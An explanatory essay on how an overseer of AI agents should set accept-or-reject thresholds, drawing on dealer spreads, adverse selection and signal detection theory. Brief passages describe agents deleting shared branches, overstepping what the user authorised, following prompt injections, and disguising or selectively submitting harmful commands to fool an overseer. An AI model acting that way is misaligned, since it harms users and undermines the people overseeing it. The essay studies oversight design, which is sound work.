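# How a less informed overseer should set acceptance thresholds against better informed AI agents

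## The approval decision and what changes when the proposer knows more

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that can take actions, such as editing files and running commands on someone's computer. Some of these actions do damage, so developers often require approval for them. The agent proposes an action, and an overseer (a person or another AI system) accepts or rejects it. Claude Code, a widely used coding agent made by Anthropic, works this way by default. Its users accept 93% of the requests they see, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

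The overseer usually knows less about the proposal than the agent does. The agent has read the code and the error messages, while the overseer may see one line of text and a button. Securities dealers face a well-studied version of this problem, and they widen the gap between their buying and selling prices because some customers know more than they do. Similarly, an AI overseer might demand a wider margin of safety from an agent that knows more. Does the information gap alone justify that? If not, the overseer's caution loses useful work for little benefit.

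### The break-even probability

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy up a software project, and the agent asks to run a command that deletes some old branches (parallel copies of the code that people work on separately). The command saves the user a little time if nobody needs the branches, but if a colleague is still working on one, it destroys that work. Anthropic keeps an internal log of real incidents like this. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches on a shared server. In another, an agent tried to restructure a live database.

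Let V be the overseer's gain from accepting a good command and L its loss from accepting a bad one, and let a rejection be worth zero. If the command has probability p of being good, accepting it is worth on average

pV − (1 − p)L

which is positive when p is greater than L/(V + L). That ratio is the break-even probability, the chance of being good at which accepting and rejecting are worth the same. With V = 1 and L = 50 it is 50/51, or 0.980. An overseer facing those stakes should turn down a command that is 97% likely to be fine. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, draws the same conclusion for banks, which can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

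The 93% acceptance rate looks odd at these stakes. If only 93% of the commands were good, a user who approved all of them would lose an average of 2.57 units per command. So either well over 93% of the commands are good, or L is much smaller than 50, or users aren't reviewing the commands carefully. Anthropic suspects that careless review is part of the explanation, and calls it approval fatigue.

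Doctors have long known this rule as Pauker and Kassirer's treatment threshold. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the harm of treating one who does not. Substituting V for B and L for H gives L/(V + L). *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) writes the rule for AI agents as (u_d − u_f)/(u_s − u_f), where u_s and u_f are the overseer's payoffs when an approved action succeeds or fails, and u_d is its payoff when it withholds approval.

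That last term can matter a good deal. Anthropic reports that when Claude Code's automatic monitor blocks a harmless command, the block usually leads to only a single retry, because the agent finds another way to do the job. If a rejection therefore still leaves the overseer with 0.8 of V, the break-even probability rises from 0.980 to 50.8/51, or 0.996. When a rejection loses little of V, the overseer has a reason to be strict that doesn't depend on what the agent knows. This reason is easy to confuse with the agent's information advantage. The examples below keep the value of a rejection at zero.

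An overseer loses L when it accepts a bad command (a false acceptance) and forgoes a gain of V when it rejects a good one (a false rejection). The useful work lost is the sum of those forgone gains. Suppose V is 1, L is 50, and 9,900 of 10,000 commands are good. An overseer that accepts everything gains 9,900 and loses 5,000, for a net 4,900. One that rejects everything lets no bad command through but loses 9,900 units of useful work. A monitor that catches 90 of the 100 bad commands and wrongly blocks 1% of the good ones nets 9,301, because it loses 99 units to its 99 false rejections and 500 to its 10 false acceptances. A false rejection rate is a fraction of the good commands and a false acceptance rate is a fraction of the bad ones, so calculating losses from these rates also requires the mix of good and bad commands and the values of V and L.

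### Being proposed is evidence

The agent's knowledge can affect the mix. The 99% above applies to all the commands that agents might submit, but the overseer sees only those they do submit. An agent that can tell good commands from bad may have used that knowledge to decide which ones to submit.

If an agent is as likely to submit a command when it is bad as when it is good, the overseer can take the 99% at face value and accept, since 0.990 is above 0.980. Now suppose the agent is three times as likely to submit a command when it is bad. For every 0.99 of good commands the overseer receives 0.03 of bad ones, so the chance that a submitted command is good falls to 0.99/1.02, or 0.971, and the overseer should reject it. If the agent instead recognises the bad commands and withholds nine in ten of them, the chance rises to 0.99/0.991, or 0.999, and the overseer can accept more freely than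 it could from an agent that knew nothing.

| How agents submit | Chance a submitted command is good | Average result of accepting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and bad alike | 0.990 | +0.49 | Accept |
| Bad ones three times as readily | 0.971 | −0.50 | Reject |
| Nine in ten bad ones withheld | 0.999 | +0.95 | Accept |

The agents could know exactly the same things in all three rows. What differs is the use they make of it.

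In general, if agents are k times as likely to submit a command when it is bad as when it is good, the probability that a submitted command is good becomes p/(p + k(1 − p)), and accepting is worthwhile as long as k is below pV/((1 − p)L). Here that limit is 1.98, so the overseer should keep accepting unless agents favour bad commands by about two to one. If 99.9% of commands had been good at the outset, the limit would have been about 20. Whether a given suspicion about agents should change the decision therefore depends on how far accepting was above break-even to begin with.

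Elkan proved a general form of this correction, which converts a probability that is right for one population into the probability that is right for a population with a different share of good cases. It assumes that the evidence looks the same as before among the good cases and among the bad ones. An informed agent can violate this assumption by disguising its bad commands as routine ones, and the correction is then too small. The payoffs may change too. Djulbegovic and colleagues stress that the classic threshold requires probabilities and payoffs to be independent of each other, but an agent that picks out its most destructive commands raises both L and the share of bad commands.

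An agent can select only on what it knows, which limits how much its selection can raise the chance that a proposed command is good. If it recognises half of the bad commands and withholds nine in ten of those, that chance rises to 0.994, rather than the 0.999 it would reach if it recognised all of them.

None of this changes the break-even probability, which depends only on the stakes. An overseer that has fully accounted for how agents choose what to submit still compares its revised probability with 0.980. Setting the acceptance threshold above break-even to allow for what the agent knows (a rejection margin) makes sense when the overseer uses a score that ignores this selection, such as a monitor's rating of each command from its text. By the same logic, the margin in the table's last row should be negative.

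### Adverse and favourable selection

The middle row is a case of adverse selection, in which the proposals that reach the overseer are worse than average because agents act on what they know. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the classic account, using the example of used cars. Sellers know the quality of their cars but buyers do not, so all cars sell at one price. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer. At a price P, only owners who value their cars at less than P will sell. Those cars are worth P/2 on average to their owners and three quarters of P to a buyer, so nobody buys at any price, even though every car could be sold on terms that benefit both sides. If sellers know no more than buyers, trade resumes. Akerlof counts the lost honest business as part of the cost of dishonesty, in addition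 to what cheated buyers lose. An overseer's false rejections should be counted in the same way.

Evidence for this pattern in insurance is mixed, though insurers expected to find it everywhere because customers know things about their own health and habits that insurers cannot see. *Propitious Selection in Insurance* (Hemenway, 1992) used survey data to show that people with motor liability cover were less likely than others to drink and drive, and suggested that cautious people both take care and buy insurance. *Selection in Insurance Markets* (Einav and Finkelstein, 2011) reviews later work that found adverse selection in some markets, the opposite in others, and no detectable selection in still others. Long-term care insurance in the United States shows the opposite of adverse selection, because cautious people are more likely to buy it and less likely to end up in a nursing home. Private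 policies that top up Medicare, the public scheme for the elderly, show it too, and the cause there may be cognitive ability, which is associated with both more cover and lower medical spending.

This is favourable selection, and the last row of the table is the oversight version of it. *Lemonade from lemons* (Kartik and Zhong, 2026) gives the condition that separates adverse from favourable selection. In its model, a buyer knows how much he values an object, and the seller, who does not know, bears a cost that may depend on that value. Selection is adverse if the cost rises with the buyer's value and favourable if it falls, though the buyer's information advantage is the same in both cases. An overseer therefore needs to find out whether the agents with most to gain from approval are the ones whose commands do most harm. Insurance data cannot settle that for AI agents, but they show that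 selection can be either adverse or favourable when one side knows more.

### Knowing more, wanting something else, and choosing what to submit

Akerlof's seller knows more than the buyer, wants a high price whatever the car is worth, and decides whether to sell. These three conditions can occur separately, though discussions of AI oversight tend to assume they occur together. Akerlof's comparison removes only the seller's extra knowledge, so it shows that this knowledge is necessary for the market to collapse, but not whether it is sufficient without the other two conditions.

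Economists who study incentives say it is not. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, identify conflicting objectives and scattered information as the two basic ingredients of the subject, and point out that either causes fairly little trouble without the other. If an agent has its own goals but no private information, the principal (the party that delegates the task) can write a contract that controls it completely. An overseer in that position would see the bad command and reject it. If information is scattered but everyone has the same goal, the remaining problem is coordination, which an older literature on "teams" had already covered without mentioning incentives.

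Coordination can still fail badly. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that proposes to fetch an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, which the human operator cannot see. Robot and operator share the same payoff, a gain of 430 if the shelf is sound and a loss of 840 if it is not, so the operator should trust the robot as long as the chance of harm is below 430/1270, or about 0.34. The operator estimates that chance at 0.30 and would approve if asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot goes ahead without asking, and the stack comes down. A wider margin would have prevented the accident, but it would also have blocked the seven in ten retrievals that are safe.

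Tong proposes a different remedy, in which the robot asks only when it knows of a hazard and the operator takes a request to mean that there is one. Every proposal that reaches the operator is then bad. By the definition above, this is the most extreme form of adverse selection, even though the agent wants exactly what the operator wants. Good intentions therefore do not guarantee a good pool of proposals, because the pool also depends on what the agent is allowed to do without asking.

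The agent's power to choose which commands to submit should also be considered separately. Suppose a rule forces it to submit every command it generates. Whatever it knows or wants, it can no longer sort them, and the overseer faces the ordinary 99%. The agent might still shape the commands, by making a harmful one look routine or by taking less care. Laffont and Martimort call this the difference between hidden knowledge and hidden action, and the two can look alike from the outside. Einav and Finkelstein note that when insured people make more claims, the reason may be that higher-risk people bought insurance or that people became less careful once they had it. Similarly, if the submitted commands are worse than the overseer expected, the agents may be picking bad ones, or they may be checking their own work less because somebody else will check it.

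Anthropic lists four reasons why a coding agent might take a dangerous action, which differ in what the agent knows and in whether anyone gains by misleading the overseer. In an honest mistake, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy, the agent does not know that the command is bad, so it has no advantage to exploit. An overeager agent is trying to help but oversteps what the user authorised. It may know what the command does and be wrong only about whether the user would mind. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, and the agent starts serving the attacker's ends. A misaligned agent pursues a goal of its own. The right decision is to block the command in all four cases, but only in the last two does the attacker or the agent stand to gain by passing a bad command off as a good one, as the seller of a bad car does.

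## Why dealers widen their prices against informed traders

A securities dealer, or market maker, offers to buy an asset at one price (the bid) and to sell it at a higher one (the ask), and trades with anyone who accepts. Many customers accept because they need cash or have savings to invest. Others accept because they know the dealer's price is wrong, and the dealer loses whatever they gain. The dealer can't tell the two groups apart, so the gap between bid and ask (the spread) has to be wide enough that profits from the first group cover losses to the second.

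### Losses to some customers, gains from others

Jack Treynor published this explanation in 1971 under the pen name Bagehot, and the *Financial Analysts Journal* later reprinted the article as Treynor (1995), *The Only Game in Town*. The dealer always loses to customers with better information, because they buy only when the ask is too low and sell only when the bid is too high. To survive, the dealer must make at least as much from everybody else. With a wider spread, it loses less on each informed trade and earns more on each uninformed one. Treynor used the argument to warn investors that even someone who picks shares at random pays the spread.

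Copeland and Galai (1983), in *Information Effects on the Bid‐Ask Spread*, turned this into a calculation by treating a dealer's two posted prices as options given away to customers. Any customer may buy at the ask or sell at the bid, and an informed customer will do so only when it is profitable. The dealer chooses the spread that maximises its expected revenue from uninformed customers minus its expected losses to informed ones. Options are worth more when prices move more, so the spread should rise with the variance of the asset's returns. It should also be narrower in busier markets.

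In Copeland and Galai's model, the private information becomes public right after each trade, so the dealer has nothing to learn from the order. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, dropped that assumption. Their dealer keeps trading while some customers still know more than it does, and it learns from the orders it receives.

### Each price is an estimate made in advance

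Glosten and Milgrom modeled a market in which a dealer's spread can come only from the difference in information between the dealer and its customers. The dealer has no costs, doesn't mind risk, and faces enough competition that it expects to make zero profit on each trade. Customers arrive anonymously, one at a time, and each buys one unit, sells one unit or leaves.

Suppose an asset will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chance. A fraction π of customers (the informed share) already know which. They buy if the answer is 100 and sell if it is 0. The other customers know nothing and are equally likely to buy or sell. For now, assume they trade whatever the price. The dealer can work out its ask in four steps:

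1. If the asset is worth 100, the next customer buys with probability π + (1 − π)/2, which equals (1 + π)/2.
2. If it is worth 0, only an uninformed customer would buy, so the probability is (1 − π)/2.
3. The two values were equally likely beforehand, and these two probabilities add up to 1. So if the next customer buys, the chance that the asset is worth 100 becomes (1 + π)/2.
4. The asset's expected value, given a purchase, is therefore 50(1 + π). That is the ask.

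The same reasoning gives a bid of 50(1 − π) when a customer sells. If a fifth of customers are informed, the dealer asks 60 and bids 40.

The dealer breaks even at these prices. Of every 100 customers, about 10 are informed buyers, who pay 60 for something worth 100, so the dealer loses 400 to them in total. About 40 are uninformed buyers, who pay 60 for something worth 50 on average, so the dealer earns 400 from them. If the dealer charged less than 60, it would lose money, and if it charged more, a competitor would undercut it.

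Each quote is thus the asset's expected value given that the trade happens. Before anyone arrives, the dealer works out what it would believe the asset is worth if the next customer bought, and charges that amount. Glosten and Milgrom describe this as a price the dealer will not regret, because after selling at 60 it thinks the asset is worth 60. That price is the dealer's best estimate for the only situation in which it will sell at 60, so the extra 10 is not a cushion. The overseer in the earlier example made the same kind of correction when it allowed for agents that submit bad commands more readily. However, an overseer that can only accept or reject cannot build the correction into a price as the dealer does.

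After one purchase at 60, the dealer puts the chance of 100 at 0.6 and repeats the calculation. A second purchase would raise that chance to

(0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.692

so the new ask is 69.2. A sale would cancel out the earlier purchase, so the new bid is 50. If the next customer also buys, the quotes move to 77.1 and 60. The spread has gone from 20 to 19.2 to 17.1, because the dealer has less left to find out. Glosten and Milgrom prove that the dealer's estimate and the customers' estimates converge as trades accumulate, as long as neither purchases nor sales dry up.

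They also show how to distinguish this kind of spread from one that only covers the dealer's costs. After the purchase at 60, the next trade happens at 69.2 with probability 0.52 or at 50 with probability 0.48. The expected price is 60, so the last price is the best forecast of the next one. If a dealer instead adds a fixed charge for its time, customers pay more when they buy and receive less when they sell, so prices bounce back and forth, and a rise tends to be followed by a fall.

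When a dealer's spread comes only from the risk that customers know more, the gap between its current estimate and its ask equals the amount a purchase would raise that estimate. If an order would hardly change the estimate, the dealer has no informational reason to charge much more than the estimate. By analogy, an overseer that wants a large margin because the agent knows more should be able to explain why the mere fact of a proposal is strong evidence that something is wrong. If it can't, the overseer needs another reason for the margin, such as that rejecting a proposal would lose little.

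In Glosten and Milgrom's model, the informational spread widens, other things being equal, when the informed customers become better informed, when there are more of them, or when the uninformed become more sensitive to price. *Axiomatic Market Making* (Feys, 2025) derives a similar formula without modelling customers. It lists eight requirements for a sensible pricing rule and shows that only one family of formulas meets them. In that family, one part of the spread reflects the cost of holding the asset and another rises in proportion to the informed share. Both parts grow with the dealer's uncertainty about the asset's value. The spread in the example above, 100π, behaves in the same way.

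### Why somebody has to trade for other reasons

If every customer is informed, π is 1 and the quotes become 100 and 0, so nobody gains from trading. This is a special case of the no-trade theorem, which Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*. The theorem applies to risk-averse traders who have already made every exchange that benefits them all, and who then receive private information. If the traders are rational and this is common knowledge, the new information can't lead them to trade again. Anyone offered a deal would infer that the other side wants it because of something they know.

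The dealer's business therefore depends on customers who have a reason to trade other than private information. Glosten and Milgrom give each customer a personal preference between money now and money later, which the dealer doesn't know and which reveals nothing about the asset. *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making* (2026) points out that the classic models all rely on such customers to avoid the no-trade result. It instead considers a single, fully informed trader who has to trade regardless of the quotes, so the quotes determine only whether that trader buys or sells.

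AI agents fall between these cases. Most of a coding agent's commands are useful without exploiting the overseer's ignorance, so the overseer can gain by accepting them. The dealer's problem gets harder when the customers who bring such gains can leave.

### When uninformed customers can walk away

So far the uninformed customers have traded at any price, which gives the dealer a captive source of income. Now suppose each of them gets a private benefit from trading, such as having cash in time to buy a house. These benefits are spread evenly between 0 and 30. Let the ask be 50 + s and the bid 50 − s, so that s is half the spread. An uninformed customer pays s more than the asset is worth on average, or receives s less, and so trades only if the private benefit is larger than s. That is true of a fraction 1 − s/30 of them. The dealer earns s from each one who trades and loses 50 − s to each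 informed customer, so it breaks even when

(1 − π)(1 − s/30)s = π(50 − s)

With 10% of customers informed, the smallest s that solves this is 6.1. It would be 5 if uninformed customers always traded. At 6.1, about a fifth of them stay away, which raises the informed share of actual trades from 10% to 12.3%, and the dealer has to charge for that higher share. Widening the spread is therefore partly self-defeating, because the uninformed customers, whose trades cover the dealer's losses to informed ones, are the first to leave.

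| Informed share of customers | Half-spread if the uninformed always trade | Half-spread if they can walk away | Uninformed trades lost | Private benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 2.7 | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 5.0 | 6.1 | 20% | 4% |
| 15% | 7.5 | 10.8 | 36% | 13% |
| 18% | 9.0 | 16.0 | 53% | 28% |
| 20% | 10.0 | No quote breaks even | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns differ because a price deters the least valuable trades first. With 10% of customers informed, the fifth of trades that don't happen would have produced only 4% of the total benefit. An overseer can't count on this effect because it may reject a very useful command as readily as a trivial one. If it does, the share of useful work lost equals the share of good commands it rejects.

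The equation has a solution only while π(1 − π) is at most 0.15, which means an informed share of up to about 18.4%. Beyond that, the dealer loses money at every spread that attracts any uninformed customers. If 20% of customers are informed, the smallest loss at such a spread is about 0.63 per customer, at a half-spread of 18.75. A dealer that must break even will therefore quote prices so far apart that nobody trades, including the 80% of customers who are uninformed.

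The share of informed customers at which the market closes depends on how much the uninformed customers value trading compared with what the informed ones can take. If the private benefits had ranged up to 50 instead of 30, the market would have stayed open until half of all customers were informed. If the uninformed have to trade at any price, Glosten and Milgrom show that the market never closes, because as the ask rises, the dealer's losses to informed customers shrink towards zero while income from the uninformed keeps growing.

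A market can also close on one side only. In one of Glosten and Milgrom's examples, where 30% of traders are informed, the dealer cannot break even at any selling price but can still break even at some buying price. Uninformed buyers in that example drop out quickly as the price rises, while uninformed sellers are less sensitive to price.

Feys also finds a sharp boundary between open and closed markets. In his formula, the market stays open only while half the spread is smaller than the largest disagreement between dealer and customers about the asset's value. A rise in uncertainty can close the market even if the share of informed customers stays the same, and he suggests that some of the market freezes of 2008 happened this way. A rule that is tolerable in calm conditions may therefore block everything when uncertainty rises.

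Glosten and Milgrom equate the shutdown with the collapse of Akerlof's used-car market. But trade doesn't always collapse completely. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026) studies an informed seller who proposes terms to an uninformed buyer, and proves that under certain regularity conditions trade achieves at least a constant fraction of the possible gains. In the dealer's market, the uninformed side proposes the terms. How much trade survives thus depends on the information gap, who makes the offer, and how values are distributed.

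### Why a closed market stays closed

A dealer learns from trades, so when the market closes, the dealer stops learning and the uncertainty that closed it remains. In the example with 20% informed, the estimate stays at 50, although one in five of the customers turned away knows the true value. Glosten and Milgrom conclude that a closed market will stay closed until the informed customers leave or their information gets out some other way. A shutdown may make the problem worse, because customers who would have revealed their information by trading keep it.

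When a customer declines to trade, later customers lose the information that the trade would have given the dealer. This loss is an externality because neither the dealer nor the customer takes it into account. Similarly, an overseer that blocks every command of a certain type will never find out how many were harmless unless somebody examines the blocked commands or tests them safely.

Glosten and Milgrom blame the shutdown partly on the requirement to break even on every trade. Everyone in their example could be better off if the dealer had to lose money on some trades and could recoup it on others. For example, suppose that in the 20% case the dealer quotes 65 and 35, although it knows those prices are too generous. Half of the uninformed customers now trade. Out of every 100 customers, 40 are uninformed and bring in 15 each, and 20 are informed and cost 35 each. The dealer loses 100,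 or 1 per customer.

In return for a small deliberate loss, the dealer gets information that lets it reopen a market that would otherwise have stayed shut. If the first customer to trade buys, the chance that the asset is worth 100 rises from one half to two thirds, because a purchase was twice as likely in that case. The dealer has sold at 65 something it now values at 66.7, an expected loss of 1.7. It can now break even with an ask of 78.5, but no bid breaks even yet. If another customer buys at 78.5, the dealer's estimate rises to 78.5 and it can break even on both sides. If the first customers sell instead, the same thing happens with the bid and ask reversed.

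To recover the loss, the dealer must later charge more than the break-even price, and a competitor that didn't pay for the information would undercut it. Glosten and Milgrom therefore suggest giving the dealer some monopoly power and limiting the gap between its buying and selling prices. *Insider Trading, Liquidity, and the Role of the Monopolist Specialist* (Glosten, 1989) develops the idea. Competing dealers expect zero profit on every trade, but a monopolist can average its profits across trades, so it can keep trading when many customers are informed. *Market Making Obligations and Firm Value* analyses contracts in which a dealer agrees with a company to keep the spread in its shares within a set width. These contracts help most where information is most unequal, which is also where a dealer without one would be most cautious.

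An AI overseer usually has no competitor to undercut it, so it is closer to Glosten's monopolist. It could accept some proposals at a small expected loss if what it learned improved later decisions enough to make up for that loss. How far it should take this depends on the stakes. The dealer in the example risked at most 35 on a trade, but an overseer can face much larger losses, so it shouldn't approve the deletion of a live database just to find out whether the agent was right.

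### Serving informed customers in order to learn

Having more informed customers has a benefit as well as a drawback if their trades are informative. Glosten and Milgrom calculated both for the case in which uninformed customers always trade. When the informed share is small, doubling it from 10% to 20% roughly doubles the spread for a given state of the dealer's knowledge, but cuts the number of trades needed for prices to absorb the information to about a quarter. Over a period long enough for the dealer to learn the value in either case, the average spread is therefore about twice as wide with 10% informed as with 20%, because the spread is half as wide at each state of knowledge but lasts for about four times as many trades.

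In that model the value never changes, so the dealer eventually learns it and the spread vanishes. In *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity*, Roşu (2022) let the value drift at random, so there is always something new to learn. He found that in the long run the share of informed customers has no effect on the spread. When few customers are informed, any one order is unlikely to come from someone who knows the value. But the dealer has also learned little from past orders, so its estimate may be far off, and an informed customer who arrives probably has a large advantage. When many customers are informed, both effects reverse. The two effects cancel exactly because in a steady state each order must remove as much uncertainty as the drift adds, and the drift doesn't depend on who is trading.

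A sudden rise in the informed share still widens Roşu's spread until the dealer catches up, while a faster-moving value widens it permanently. His result also assumes that uninformed customers are always willing to trade. If they could refuse, the temporary widening might close the market before the spread could narrow again. The case for tolerating informed customers therefore depends on the market staying open through the period when they cost the dealer the most.

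Since late 2024, researchers have studied how much this learning is worth and how else a dealer can protect itself. Agsha, Drissi and Sánchez-Betancourt (2024), in *Strategic Learning and Trading in Broker-Mediated Markets*, modelled a broker who serves one informed trader alongside uninformed ones and can also trade in a wider market. The broker uses the informed trader's orders to estimate what that trader knows, then uses the estimate to trade and manage risk. The gain is about as large as transaction costs. A broker who watched only market prices did no better than one who followed a simple fixed rule. The useful information came from the informed trader's orders, so a broker who refused to serve that trader would have lost it.

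*The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability* (Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin, 2026) studied the same trade-off in a simulation. Several dealers with different information learned to set quotes by trial and error, while customers arrived in bursts and the researchers varied how strongly orders responded to the asset's true value. Informed orders hurt dealers most when such orders were few. As the informed fraction grew, dealers' profits tended to rise because prices followed the true value more closely. The rise was uneven, which the paper attributes partly to randomness in how the dealers learned. The result comes from one simulated market, but it agrees with Glosten and Milgrom's calculation that a few informed customers can cause more trouble over time than many.

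Some informed customers cost a dealer more than others. Barzykin, Bergault and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Quoting under Adverse Selection and Price Reading*, model a dealer that can offer different prices to different groups of clients. When a client sells, the price falls by an amount that depends on how well informed that client's group tends to be. A dealer that already owns the asset then loses on everything it holds, so the order costs it more than it would cost a dealer with no holdings. They deliberately assume that the dealer gains no exclusive knowledge from seeing its clients' orders, so the model leaves out any benefit from learning.

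A dealer can also reduce its disadvantage instead of widening its prices to cover it. In *How Much Screening Buys a Second?*, Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues (2026) compare updating quotes more often with turning away orders that look informed. Automated trading pools on the Ethereum blockchain may leave a price unchanged for about twelve seconds, during which anyone watching a faster exchange can exploit it. Using data from four such pools in mid-2026, they calculate that a dealer updating every twelve seconds would have to screen out at least 84.5% of informed orders to match the spread of one that updates every second and screens nobody. The figure would be 71.1% if price changes followed a bell curve. The analysis holds the number of uninformed customers fixed, so it leaves out how wider spreads can drive those customers away and eventually close the market.

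The width of a spread can also be a poor guide to how unequal information is. *Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information* (2026) examines markets where one dealer, rather than a customer, becomes better informed. The other dealers have a reason to widen their quotes, because they are left with worse trades, and a reason to narrow them, because the informed dealer is taking their business. In the paper's simulations, the informed dealer's advantage changes who makes money and who bears the losses, but it doesn't show up in the spreads.

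Accepting more proposals in order to learn is worthwhile only if the overseer finds out how they turned out and can apply that to later ones. A dealer usually sees soon what an asset is worth, because other people trade it and news comes out. An overseer that accepts a harmful command may not discover the harm for months, or ever.

### A different idea with a similar name

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) uses the idea of a dealer for a different purpose. It proposes training one AI model to predict what a person will conclude about a question, and a second model to produce arguments that shift the prediction as much as possible. The exchange continues until the prediction stops changing, and the prediction should then reflect what the person would think after hearing all the relevant arguments. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) classes the proposal as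 a variant of debate, a method in which AI systems argue before a human judge.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a version in which the first model gives its own answer and revises it as the arguments come in. Average accuracy across the Qwen3 family of models rose by 6% to 10%, depending on the test. The gains for GPT and Llama models were mostly smaller, and their average accuracy fell slightly on a test of reasoning about justice. The same model played both parts, and the researchers assumed good faith on both sides. In Hubinger's proposal, the market is itself the oversight procedure and its price has no spread, so the proposal doesn't show how wide a margin an overseer should demand from an agent that knows more.

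## How far an accept-or-reject overseer should raise its bar

A dealer that widens its spread earns more from each uninformed customer who still trades, but an overseer that raises its threshold doesn't get more value from each proposal it still accepts. The overseer benefits only by avoiding harm, and it loses useful work when it rejects good proposals, so it can't copy the dealer's calculation.

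The overseer's threshold is easiest to calculate when the mix of good and bad proposals stays the same however strict the overseer is. Agents that respond to the threshold would change that mix.

### A cutoff for suspicion

Suppose the overseer gives every command a suspicion score. The scores of good commands follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of bad commands follow the same curve centred on d. The distance d measures how well the overseer can tell bad commands from good ones. If the agent knows exactly which commands are bad, a small d means a large information gap. The overseer rejects any command that scores above a cutoff, so a lower cutoff is stricter.

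Psychologists call this model signal detection theory and use it to study how people decide on unclear evidence. It separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. The best cutoff takes four steps to find:

1. A bad command receives the score x more often than a good one does by a factor of exp(dx − d²/2), which is the ratio of the heights of the two curves at x.
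2. Let h be the harmful share, the fraction of submitted commands that are bad. At score x, accepting gains (1 − h)V from good commands for every hL × exp(dx − d²/2) that it loses on bad ones.
3. Gain and loss are equal when exp(dx − d²/2) = K, where K = (1 − h)V/(hL).
4. Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the cutoff, x* = d/2 + ln(K)/d.

K is what the overseer would gain on all the good commands, divided by what it would lose on all the bad ones, if it accepted everything. In the branch-deletion example, with h = 1%, V = 1 and L = 50, K is 9,900/5,000, or 1.98. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) derives the same rule but measures the cutoff from the midpoint between the curves, which removes the d/2 term.

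The formula contains no rejection margin, because a command that scores exactly x* has a 0.980 chance of being good, which is the break-even probability. When d changes, the cutoff moves only because a given score now corresponds to a different probability that the command is good.

| Distance d | Cutoff x* | Good commands rejected | Bad commands accepted | Net gain per 10,000 commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
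| 3 | 1.73 | 4.2% | 10% | 8,980 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 9.0% | 26% | 7,730 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 11.8% | 57% | 5,860 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 5.3% | 87% | 5,040 |

An overseer with d = 2 would end up roughly 200 units worse off if it tried to be more careful by lowering its cutoff from 1.34 to 1. In every 10,000 commands, it would stop about 10 more bad ones, which saves 482 units, but it would also reject about 680 more good ones.

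### Why false rejections rise and then fall

As d shrinks and the curves move together, the overseer always does worse and accepts more of the bad commands. False rejections rise from 4.2% to 11.8% and then fall to 5.3%, because shrinking d has two opposing effects on the cutoff. Bad commands get lower scores, so the overseer has to lower its cutoff to keep catching them. But each score also becomes weaker evidence, so it takes a more extreme score to outweigh the overseer's prior belief that a command is good. That prior probability is 0.990, which is high enough to accept a command without further evidence. An overseer whose score is worthless should therefore accept everything, for a net gain of 4,900.

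When K is above 1, the cutoff is strictest at d = √(2 ln K), where it also equals √(2 ln K). For K = 1.98, both are 1.17, and the overseer rejects 12.1% of good commands. That is the largest share any overseer of this stream should reject, however poorly it can tell good commands from bad. If only one command in a thousand were bad, the maximum would be 0.7%.

Below K = 1 the result reverses. K equals 1 when the harmful share h is V/(V + L), or 1.96% at these stakes, and accepting the average command then breaks even. Above that share, an overseer with a worthless score has no reason to accept anything. The next table gives the share of good commands that the overseer should reject for the original stream, when the loss doubles, and when the harmful share triples.

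| Distance d | h = 1%, L = 50 (K = 1.98) | h = 1%, L = 100 (K = 0.99) | h = 3%, L = 50 (K = 0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2% | 6.7% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 16.0% | 21.7% |
| 1 | 11.8% | 31.2% | 47.4% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 40.9% | 73.3% |
| 0 (score is worthless) | 0% | 100% | 100% |

So the agent knowing more than the overseer doesn't settle whether the overseer should be stricter. Lowering d from 1 to 0.5 makes the overseer more lenient in the first stream and stricter in the other two. But a higher harmful share or a larger loss lowers K and makes the overseer stricter at every d above zero. h is the overseer's counterpart to the dealer's informed share.

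A poorly informed overseer's cutoff is also much more sensitive to h and L. Doubling L lowers the cutoff by ln(2)/d, which is 0.23 at d = 3 but 1.39 at d = 0.5. An overseer that can learn little from each command therefore depends more on good estimates of how many commands are bad and how much damage they do. Maniscalco and colleagues note more generally that when two possibilities are hard to tell apart, the best cutoff becomes extreme, and the prior odds determine in which direction.

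At the bottom right of the table, the overseer rejects nearly everything, much as the dealer's market closed, and stops learning from what it accepts.

### Accuracy is the wrong target

*"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory* (Lynn and Barrett, 2014) shows that the most accurate cutoff is often not the most valuable one. In one of its simulated tasks, a false alarm loses 15 points and a missed detection loses only 1. An observer with the best bias is right less often than a neutral observer (82% of the time rather than 84%) but averages more points (7.5 rather than 7.1).

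The difference is much larger when harm is rare and costly. An overseer with d = 2 that wanted to be right as often as possible would ignore the stakes and set K at 99. Its cutoff would be 3.30, and it would make the right decision on 99% of commands but let through 90% of the bad ones. Its net gain would be 5,380. With the cutoff from the formula, it would be right on only 91% of commands but would gain 7,730.

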